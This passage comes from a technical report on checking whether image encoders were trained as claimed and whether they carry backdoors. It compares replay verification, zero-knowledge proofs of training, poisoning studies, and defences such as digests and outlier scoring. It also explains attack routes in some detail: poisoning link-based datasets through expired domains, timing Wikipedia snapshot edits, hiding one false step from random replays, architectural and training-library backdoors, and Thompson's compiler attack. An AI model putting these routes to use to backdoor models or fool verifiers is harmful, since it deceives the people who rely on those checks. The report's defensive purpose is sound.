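5. If the companies disagree about the operation or its inputs, she can settle the matter from the network's design and the earlier digests. If they disagree only about the output, she computes that one operation herself.

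In this example, each company replays about 5.3% of the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter language model take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 checkpoints would cut the replay to about 1% but require a few terabytes of storage. The customer needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde would expose the Roadview engineer's last-minute change if the second company were honest. If both companies were dishonest, the customer might accept a backdoored model.

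The main burden is a second full training run. Both companies must also use software that gives identical bits on different hardware, because otherwise their results would differ even if both were honest. In the 2025 tests on an A100 GPU, Gensyn's RepOps library added 67% to the training time of a language model with about a billion parameters and 312% to that of DistilBERT, a text encoder with 66 million parameters. Arun and colleagues attribute the difference to DistilBERT's smaller calculations and to operations they had not optimised.

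In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and logs some of the rounding decisions so that an auditor can copy them. Arun and colleagues report that this makes training only 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for GPT-2, a language model, but the log takes 18 MB per step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would produce a 1.8 TB log. The method also assumes that hardware differences stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

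### SciCheck's two checks

SciCheck is for scientists who want to verify each other's models. It assumes that two honest runs will end with different weights, so the verifier can't simply compare digests.

The scientist posts the dataset, network and settings to a public ledger before training. The verifier trains her own model following the same plan and records statistics about its gradients, such as their average size. Software checks whether the scientist's reported statistics resemble the verifier's. The verifier also replays 10 randomly chosen stretches of 50 training steps each, starting from checkpoints whose digests the scientist has posted to the ledger.

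Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It rejected every run in which they had corrupted the labels or reversed the signs of some gradients, and it rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Most of this accuracy came from the replays. Checking the statistics cannot catch a scientist who copies them from an honest run.

In tests of SciCheck, some scientists faked part of the training run. If a tenth of the stretches in a run are fake, the chance that checking 10 at random misses every fake is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. SciCheck accepted between 31% and 47% of such runs in the tests.

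A backdoor could require tampering with only one stretch, and Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching that at 1.5% to 12%, depending on the length of the run. The margin allowed for rounding also gives an attacker room to tamper undetected. For the convolutional network, the closest of the three to a typical image encoder, the permitted error was as high as 84% of the distance the weights moved in a stretch. One stretch passed even though the scientist had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

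The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trains a model of her own. If the software is reproducible, she would do better to repeat the run and compare digests, which would take less compute and reveal even a single false step.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a party correctly trained a model on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about the model or the data. These proofs usually cover every training step, so a false step has a negligible chance of passing verification.

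The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and weights. Like a digest, a commitment fixes the contents, but it also lets the trainer prove facts about the data and weights later without disclosing them. The trainer then expresses the training as a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two techniques that carry out much of this process.

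One is sumcheck, which handles the long sums in matrix multiplication. Suppose the trainer claims that $g(x,y)=3x+y+2xy$ adds up to 10 over the four combinations of $x$ and $y$ in which each is 0 or 1. The verifier can check this as follows:

1. The trainer adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$ and sends the result, $g_1(x)=8x+1$. The verifier confirms that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=1+9=10$.
2. She picks a random value for $x$, say 5. The trainer now has to show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=g_1(5)=41$.
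3. The trainer sends $g_2(y)=g(5,y)=11y+15$. She confirms that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=15+26=41$.
4. She picks a random value for $y$, say 7, and confirms that $g(5,7)$ and $g_2(7)$ are both 92.

If the trainer had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false $g_1$ to pass the first check. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random $x$ from a huge range would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and the verifier never adds up the terms herself. In a real proof, she gets the final value of $g$ from the commitments.

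The other technique, a lookup, handles functions such as exponentials. The trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

A proof covering many training steps could become very long. Kaizen, a 2024 system, avoids this by making each proof cover both the current step and the validity of the previous proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that the final proof therefore does not grow with the length of the run.

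### What proofs of training cost

The verifier usually needs a few seconds at most, but the trainer's share of the work is large enough to be an obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a convolutional image network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* notes that Kaizen's figure is for a simplified version with 10 million parameters, and reports training and auditing a step of VGG-11 in 6 seconds by repeating the computation. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a faster proof for networks built from ReLU units, and can combine proofs for different layers and steps.

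Work on larger models has concentrated on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers all the calculations in a LoRA step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used, so the reported speed is hard to interpret.

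| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| *zkDL* | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second, according to Liu and Sharma |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Size not reported, LoRA only | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

Xia and colleagues estimate that a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. At that ratio, proving the 48-hour contrastive run that Feng and colleagues describe would take about five and a half years. The proof could take even longer, because contrastive training updates the whole network. The networks, hardware and security settings differ, so these figures indicate only rough scale.

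The proofs also use whole numbers instead of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A supplier would have to train the encoder with the same arithmetic, or the proof would apply to slightly different weights from the ones the supplier released.

Liang and colleagues reduce the work by proving a finished language model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing first prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but the test, like any held-out test, can miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test texts.

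In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that proofs could work for the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

A proof can show that Roadview trained on a particular dataset while keeping the pictures private. But that secrecy also makes it harder to check for backdoors, because somebody still needs to look through the pictures for poisoned ones.

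### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, brings random replay close to the cost of ordinary training. A recording program runs beside the training code on the trainer's machines. For each step, it does the following:

1. It records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, along with digests of the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
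2. When the trainer has finished the step, it records a sketch of the new weights and a digest of the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from these entries, the previous record, a number unique to the run and a secret of its own. In the experiments, 1% of the results called for a replay.
4. If the step is due for a replay, it repeats the step with the declared training code and compares the sketch and the full optimizer state. It also picks one weight at random and records both versions of it.
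5. It signs the record, which includes a digest of the previous one, and replaces its signing key.

The trainer must commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will replay it. The chain of digests also stops the trainer from editing an old record unnoticed.

The customer makes all her checks without replaying any of the run. She checks the signatures and the random draws, then confirms that the first record matches the starting weights, that each step begins with the values the previous one ended with, and that the record contains the full digest of the released weights. Her computer can process the record as a stream, so it needs little memory even for a long run.

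Data digests could help a customer look for undeclared pictures. The current system digests short stretches of text, so a customer can search for a particular passage. A version for encoders could digest each picture before cropping. The customer could then flag any picture in the record that is missing from the published dataset.

### What the weight sketch can miss

A full digest of all the weights at every step would slow training down, as it did for Open-1B. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix $\theta$, which has $d$ columns, by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with only $l$ columns:

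$$r=\theta Q$$

The columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The program records a digest of the much smaller result $r$.

Suppose, for example, that a row has four weights, $(0.3,-0.1,0.5,0.2)$, and $Q$ is a single column with 0.5 in every place. The row's sketch is half the sum of its weights, 0.45. Raising one weight by 0.1 changes the sketch to 0.50, so the check catches the change. To keep the sketch at 0.45, an attacker has to change at least one other weight.

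In general, a change that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it touches. If a row has 4,096 weights and $l$ is 1% of that, rounded up to 41, the attacker must alter at least 42 of them.

This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. If a false step leaves the sketch and the optimizer's state exactly as they should be, a replay can expose it only through the one weight that the program picks at random. Liu and Sharma's proof limits the chance that such a step escapes to

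$$1-p\,\frac{G}{|\Theta|}$$

apart from a negligible term, where $G$ is the smallest number of weights that the attacker could have altered and $|\Theta|$ is the total. With $p$ at 1% and 42 altered weights out of 2.02 billion, the guaranteed chance of detection is about one in 5 billion. Even 300 such steps would raise it to only about one in 16 million. The simple formula $(1-p)^k$ therefore holds only for false steps that a replay is sure to expose, such as those that disturb the sketch or the optimizer's state.

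Hiding a useful change from the sketch may be difficult in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million parameters using only changes in directions that the sketch should not register. Every altered model they report produced a detectable difference, and keeping that difference small made it harder to change the model's answers on the chosen texts without disturbing its ordinary behaviour. They tested only one small language model and did not try to plant a backdoor with a trigger in this experiment.

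### Speed and detection rates

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, trained on two GPUs. When the system replayed 1% of the steps, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Much of the saving comes from copying the optimizer's state to ordinary memory while the GPUs exchange data. If the same overhead applied to Feng and colleagues' 48-hour run, it would add up to about nine hours.

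Nobody has tested the system on an image encoder, but its replay would suit contrastive training because it runs on the trainer's own machines, which already have room for the whole batch. The hardware is also the same as in the original step, so deterministic software should be enough to make the results match.

In tests on the 100-million-parameter model, Liu and Sharma swapped, added and removed training texts. The system almost always detected these changes at the amounts that earlier research considers enough for effective poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which made many steps false. An attacker who put all the poisoned texts into one undeclared step would have a 99% chance of avoiding a replay.

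Liu and Sharma overstate how hard it is for an attacker to get past the checks by repeating the training run until one passes. They say this would take an average of 100 full runs. That is true if each run contains about 458 false steps, but an attacker with one false step would usually succeed on the first run.

A higher replay rate would catch more false steps, but replaying half the steps would add roughly half the compute of training and still miss a single false step half the time. It might be better to combine the random replays with a rule that always replays the last steps and those with the largest changes.

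### The starting state and the recording program

Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the true starting weights and optimizer state, and that a trainer can't hide much in the starting weights because the verifier can inspect them. With an encoder, inspection can miss both a planted random layer and a backdoor in another supplier's encoder. The customer therefore still needs either starting weights from a public seed or the same checks on the encoder that supplied them.

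She also needs to see the training code. Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep it secret, since the system checks only that every step used the same code. This protects commercial secrets, but a trainer could declare code that includes the BadEncoder loss and still produce a valid record.

The recording program is a greater weakness. It runs on the trainer's machine and holds the signing keys, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, alter it or extract its code. If this assumption is wrong, the trainer can sign a record of a run that never happened, and the random replays no longer provide protection.

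Liu and Sharma tested this by giving the program to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asking it to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is some evidence that a casual attempt would fail, but a company that wants to hide a backdoor could have skilled people work on it for months. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not commission a professional security audit, and they do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure.

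The program also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference as best-effort. In their threat model, the attacker controls an ordinary user account. A trainer who owns the machines also controls the operating system, which makes it easier to watch the program or alter its memory.

Liu and Sharma assume a stronger version in their proofs, in which the recording program supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but in practice they used obfuscation because it is faster. The program could also run in a trusted execution environment, though the trainer might still be able to attack the hardware physically.

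Someone other than the trainer could also collect the evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that devices on the network capture the data passing between the trainer's machines, and that verifiers re-execute a random sample of the computation in a separate facility with no outside connection. MIRI keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for when they mature. Capturing data on the network would remove the need to trust a program on the trainer's computer. However, the trainer would have to let outsiders install equipment in its data centre before training began, so this method would not help a customer considering an encoder that already exists.

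## Inspecting the published data, starting weights and tools

A customer who has verified the match claim by repeating the training run still needs to inspect the data, starting weights and software. If someone added poisoned images to the dataset, a faithful replay reproduces the backdoor bit for bit.

An outsider who can only contribute pictures has to plant a backdoor by poisoning the data. *DEFUSE* (2026), which describes a method for detecting pictures that contain a trigger, also considers an attacker who controls the network's architecture and the whole training pipeline. That attacker could hide a backdoor anywhere in the training recipe.

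### How few poisoned items an attacker needs

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked encoders that learn from captioned pictures, as CLIP does. They used Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. They pasted a small checkerboard patch onto various pictures and gave each one a caption that mentioned the target class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the trigger worked 50% of the time. The encoders' accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall significantly.

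An attacker who wants the encoder to misclassify one particular picture, with no trigger, needs even less poisoned data. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million were enough in 40% of attempts.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind BackdoorIDS) reports a 100% success rate with the same share of poisoned pairs. The captions probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues appear to have used the stock sentences that CLIP users compare pictures with, such as "a photo of a banana", while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the dataset.

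Many encoders learn from pictures alone, so the attacker can't use a caption to connect the trigger to the target. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, exploit random cropping instead. They place two pictures side by side in one image, for example a dog and a panda, with the trigger at the centre of the panda picture. Training takes two random crops of each image and pulls their embeddings together. When one crop shows the dog and the other shows the trigger on the panda, the network learns to connect the trigger with dogs and to ignore the panda.

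Other encoders learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) found that a single trigger on each poisoned picture barely worked against these encoders, probably because training often hid the trigger. Putting nine copies on each poisoned picture raised the attack's success rate to 98.89% on CIFAR10, though the encoders had learned from only 20 classes of ImageNet pictures.

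The evidence from language models is more systematic. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

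| Source | Training data | Poisoned items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million image-caption pairs | 300 | Trigger worked 50% of the time |
| Huang, Erfani and colleagues | About 2.3 million pairs | About 230 | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, CLIP | 50,000 pairs | 250 | 93.1% when trained from scratch |
| Chen and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | About 130,000 pictures | About 650 | 64.8% to 97.1%, depending on the training method |
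| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 50,000 pictures | About 2,500 | 72.6% to 85.6%, depending on the training method |
| Souly and colleagues | 6 to 260 billion tokens of text | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |

Souly and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. If the same were true of encoders, a bigger dataset would offer no protection. Nobody has shown this, and the few available figures suggest that larger datasets do require more poisoned examples. In attacks on one chosen picture, Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned image-caption pairs in 3 million, but only 20% with 15 in 15 million. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports 60% success with 1,000 poisoned images in a dataset of 400 million,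 without any control over the captions. These experiments differ in other ways too, so the trend is uncertain. But even 1,000 images are very few to look for among 400 million.

Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned texts into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned texts in a certain number of separate steps. If so, an attacker can't easily hide all the poison in one step, which may help a verifier who replays a random sample of steps.

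### Datasets that change after publication

The largest image datasets are usually lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users have to download the pictures from the original sites. Publishing only the links avoids storage costs and some copyright and privacy problems. But two people who download the same dataset a year apart may get different pictures.

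Carlini and colleagues show how an attacker could use this:

1. He looks through the list for pictures on web domains whose owners have let them expire.
2. He buys some of those domains.
3. He puts poisoned pictures at the listed addresses.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets his pictures, with the original captions.

In 2023 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of image links, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, 40 times as many as Carlini and colleagues needed for their attack. A dataset can be vulnerable from the day it is released, because some domains expire while the links are being collected. On the day COYO-700M, another such list, was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

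To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and counted the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the data, such as domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC3M they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they could check only a sample of the domains.

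The remedy is to publish a digest of each picture alongside its link. The downloading program computes the digest of whatever it receives and discards the picture if the two differ. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added digests. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular downloading program, an option to check the digests.

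The digests protect a customer only from changes made after somebody computed them, so they don't help if the pictures were already poisoned. They also rely on the maintainer to be honest and give everyone the same list.

Snapshots of a live site have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a regular schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the software would copy a given article. An attacker could edit the article just beforehand, and even if a volunteer reversed the edit minutes later, the poisoned version would stay in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Checking the snapshot's digest would not reveal the edit, because the digest is computed from the poisoned copy. Copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back while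 editors review it, would make the attack harder.

### Why missing pictures prevent a replay

Digests also reveal how quickly a list of links decays. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original CC3M pictures from 2018, and compared them with what the links returned in 2023:

| Pictures in CC3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still identical to the original | 1.1 million |

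Most of the 1.8 million altered pictures were probably harmless, since websites often resize or recompress their images. A customer who enforces the digests would still lose two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of it, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Training on the remaining pictures might produce a good encoder, but not the same one. An exact replay fails at the first batch with a missing or altered picture. If one picture in 1,000 were missing, a batch of 1,024 would be complete only 36% of the time, so the replay would probably fail within the first few steps.

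The supplier can prevent this by keeping the exact files it used and giving auditors access to them. It should also publish their digests. A provenance record with only the digest of the list of links proves very little, because the pictures behind the links can change while the list stays the same. The maintainer's digests can't replace the supplier's, since the supplier may have downloaded the pictures on a different date.

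### What widely used encoders disclose

Huang and colleagues, who designed BackdoorIDS, note that users of a third-party encoder often can't get its original training data. That is true of most of the best-known encoders. The table describes the main public releases of each family. Individual OpenCLIP models differ, so a customer should check the one she wants.

| Encoder | Training data | Training code | Seeds | Checkpoints | Starting weights |
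|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP models on open datasets | Lists of links and captions, some with digests | Yes | The code has a default, which a run can override | Usually only the finished weights | Usually random, and not published separately |
| OpenAI's CLIP (2021) | No | No, only code for running the model | No | Only the finished weights | Random, according to OpenAI, and not published |
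| Meta's DINOv3 (2025) | No | Yes | Little use without the data | Only the finished weights | Smaller versions learn from the largest one, which Meta released |
| Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) | No | In part | Little use without the data | Only the finished weights | Not published |

A customer can't replay the training of CLIP, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, or search their data for poisoned examples, so she has to rely on the supplier's reputation and on tests of the finished model.

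OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reimplements CLIP's training, comes closest to being checkable. A customer can read its code and inspect whatever remains of the data. But she probably can't repeat a run exactly, because some pictures are missing and ordinary training software doesn't produce exactly the same results on different hardware. LAION has also withdrawn its original lists of image links and replaced them with a cleaned version. Encoders trained on a fixed collection of files, such as the versions of MAE trained on ImageNet, don't depend on links that can stop working.

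Suppliers could disclose more, as some developers of language models do. Souly and colleagues ran part of their study on Pythia, a family of language models with published code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. These let them resume training from the halfway point and test the effect of adding poisoned data.

### Removing duplicates and looking for outliers

An inspector who has the data can start by removing duplicates, since an attacker may use the same picture many times. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't stop a careful attacker. Carlini and Terzis note that an attacker can add faint noise to each copy and change a few words in the captions without weakening the attack. An attacker who wants to plant a trigger pastes it onto different pictures, so removing duplicates wouldn't catch those pictures.

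A better method is to look for pictures with unusual embeddings, because a backdoored encoder places triggered pictures far from ordinary ones. When poisoned pictures are rare, a random batch usually contains at most one, so any poisoned picture in the batch has no close neighbours there.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues measure this with a standard formula for detecting outliers. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from the embedding of picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

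$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If $k$ is 2, $d_k(q)$ is 0.6, and $d_k$ is 0.2 and 0.3 for its two neighbours, the score is $(3+2)/2=2.5$. An ordinary picture is about as crowded as its neighbours, so it scores close to 1.

The table gives some of the results on CC3M. "Detection" is the chance that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

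| Attack | ResNet-50: trigger success | ResNet-50: detection | Vision transformer: trigger success | Vision transformer: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Patch, with original captions | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
| Faint second image over the whole picture | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |

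Detection was weakest when the attacker added patches to pictures that kept their accurate captions. The attacker chooses pictures that already show the target class, so the captions don't look wrong. The method also worked less well with vision transformers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data, whatever kind of encoder the supplier then trains.

Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with about 4 and 11 hours for two older methods. But the inspector first needs an encoder that has learned from the suspect data, and training one on CC3M took about 100 GPU-hours. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, LAION-400M would need about 18,000 GPU-hours. A customer vetting an encoder could skip the training because she already has a model that learned from the data, although nobody appears to have tested how well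 this works for the encoders in the disclosure table.

The results come from existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues' composite pictures may also be harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested DeDe, the method that rebuilds pictures from their embeddings, and its detection score on the same scale fell from 87% on CIFAR10 to 58% on the larger ImageNet-100.

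### Retraining without the suspect pictures

Once the inspector has ranked the pictures, somebody can remove the highest-scoring ones and train again. Huang, Erfani and colleagues removed 10% of CC3M and trained encoders from scratch. Most of the triggers then worked less than 1% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Removing 1% was enough for the patch trigger, but that still meant discarding about 23,000 pairs to get rid of some 230 poisoned ones. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a picture is poisoned.

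Accuracy held up partly because many of the outliers were useless anyway. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the old captions.

The inspector could instead remove pictures by source, for example those from domains that changed owner after the list came out. Carlini and colleagues also suggest keeping only image-caption pairs that appear on many websites, since an attacker would have to control many sites to get their pairs accepted. This rule would throw away many good pictures that appear only once.

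Retraining produces a new encoder, but it doesn't show whether the original had a backdoor unless the inspector has a trigger to try on both. She might get one by finding the poisoned pictures and looking at what they have in common, or by using a scanner that reconstructs triggers. If the trigger works on the original encoder and fails on the new one, she has good evidence that the removed pictures caused the backdoor.

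A supplier can also change the training method. Chen and colleagues' attack depends on random crops that separate the two halves of a composite picture. When they required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, the trigger's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, a loss few suppliers would accept.

### A possible backdoor that nobody planted

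While checking the unmodified CC3M dataset, Huang, Erfani and colleagues noticed 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They suspected that the repetition had accidentally created a backdoor. Using a variant of Neural Cleanse, they reconstructed a trigger for that caption from their own encoder. The trigger worked 92.38% of the time when pasted onto ordinary pictures. They did the same with an encoder released by OpenCLIP and got 98.92%.

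They take this to confirm an accidental backdoor in a popular public model. The evidence is suggestive, but a search can often find a patch that misleads a clean model too. A comparison with captions that appear only once would strengthen the case. The OpenCLIP encoder was also trained on CC12M, a larger collection, so the count of 798 doesn't show how often the cakes appeared in its training data.

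If the researchers are right, a dataset can make the clean-recipe claim false even when everyone involved was honest. An attacker could find the trigger the same way the researchers did, without altering the training data.

### Starting weights from an earlier model

A clean dataset is not enough if training began with somebody else's encoder, and the customer may have to check a long chain of earlier models. Among other models, Jin and colleagues experimented with a CLIP encoder that someone had already fine-tuned on two versions of ImageNet, so a supplier who starts from it inherits at least three rounds of training.

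Shen and colleagues show that inspecting the latest dataset can't rule out a backdoor. They planted backdoors directly in two published encoders, MAE and CAE, without poisoning any training data. The triggers worked between 66% and 99% of the time in classifiers built on these encoders. The researchers tried three defences, which examine datasets, models and inputs respectively. The dataset defence worked well against poisoned training data, but none of the three detected the backdoors in the published encoders.

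Further training on clean data may weaken an inherited backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 clean training steps, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Relying on this would be unwise, because Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoors become active during this kind of training.

Suppliers often train a small encoder to imitate a larger one, called the teacher, as Meta did with the smaller versions of DINOv3. Even if the small encoder starts from random weights, it could acquire a backdoor from the teacher if the training pictures contain the trigger or something like it. The customer should therefore treat the teacher as part of the training recipe.

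The chain ends when the customer reaches random starting weights that she can regenerate from a public seed, or an encoder that she decides to trust. If the earliest encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, she has to stop there because OpenAI has not released its training data. An encoder trained from random weights is much easier to check, but training it takes more computing.

### Backdoors in the network's layout

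A backdoor can also be in the code that defines the network. For example, an attacker could add a small side branch that detects a checkerboard pattern using only fixed operations, such as averaging and taking the maximum, so it has no weights for training to change. The branch's output is close to zero on ordinary pictures but large enough to overwhelm the embedding when the pattern appears.

Retraining doesn't remove a backdoor branch built into the model's architecture, even with clean data and fresh random weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). A replay of the training that uses the supplier's architecture will match the supplied encoder perfectly and reproduce the backdoor.

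The layout is far easier to inspect than the weights because it is usually a few hundred lines of code. If the supplier says the encoder is a standard ResNet-50 or vision transformer, the customer can load the weights into a trusted, independent version of that design and use it instead of the supplier's code. This removes the extra branch. She should also compare the two versions' outputs on ordinary pictures, since a clear difference means the supplier's layout is not the standard one. If the design is unusual, somebody has to read the code and work out what each part is for.

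### Compilers and training libraries

Reading all the source code still leaves the tools that turn it into a running program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that controls logins.
2. He makes it recognise its own source code as well. Whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it inserts both changes.
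3. He compiles the altered compiler and then deletes the changes from the source code.

The published source code of both programs is now clean. But anyone who uses the existing compiler to build a new one from that source gets another compromised compiler, which still adds the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write themselves, however closely they read the source.

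The best-known reply is David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. A difference suggests that one of the compilers is adding something that isn't in the source. The second compiler can have a backdoor, as long as it isn't the same one as the suspect compiler's.

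Developers can also reduce the number of ready-made tools they depend on. They start with a program small enough for a person to read, then use it to build a simple compiler, which builds a better one, and so on. Since 2022, people have been able to build the Guix operating system from a 357-byte starting program.

For an encoder, a training library is probably an easier target than a compiler. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attacker who alters only the code that computes the loss and never sees the training data or the finished model. The altered code copies incoming images, adds the trigger to the copies, and trains the network on those too. This happens in memory, so the dataset stays clean. A customer who repeats the run with the same library gets the same backdoor.

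Wheeler's method doesn't carry over easily, because it would need two independent training libraries that produce the same bits.

A customer can still make a rougher comparison by computing the gradient with both libraries, on the same checkpoint and batch of pictures, and checking whether the results agree to within rounding error. An extra loss term that pulls triggered pictures towards a target would normally change the gradient by much more than that. The comparison would miss a library that alters the gradient only on rare steps, or only when it detects a large training run on a cluster.

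The supplier can record the exact version and digest of every library, for instance in a bill of materials. If somebody later finds a backdoor in one version, customers can look up which encoders were trained with that version.

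## Deciding whether to accept an encoder

A customer can rarely run every check, and each check works against only some attackers. Before downloading an encoder, she should decide which results would make her accept it, which would make her reject it, and what she will do if the evidence is incomplete.

### An admission gate with three outcomes

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before a team trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and always records the decision. It is designed for language models, but little in it is specific to text.

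The supplier provides two sets of claims. The training claims describe how it made the model:

- the datasets, with their versions or digests, and how the supplier sampled from them
- the training scripts, settings and code version
- the software libraries and the system image
- the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds
- the type of processor and the driver versions
- the start and end times, and digests of the logs and output files

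The release claims describe what the customer is about to load:

- the name, version and digest, and optionally the signer's identity
- the file format, which should be one that cannot run code when loaded
- whether the release includes custom code
- the results of scans for malware and unsafe packages
- the results of basic tests
- the permissions the model needs, such as network access

The supplier signs the training claims as in-toto statements and puts the release claims in a CycloneDX bill of materials. The design records the seeds only as hashes. A customer can check a seed against its hash if the supplier discloses the seed later, but she can't start a replay from a hash, so she should ask for the seeds themselves.

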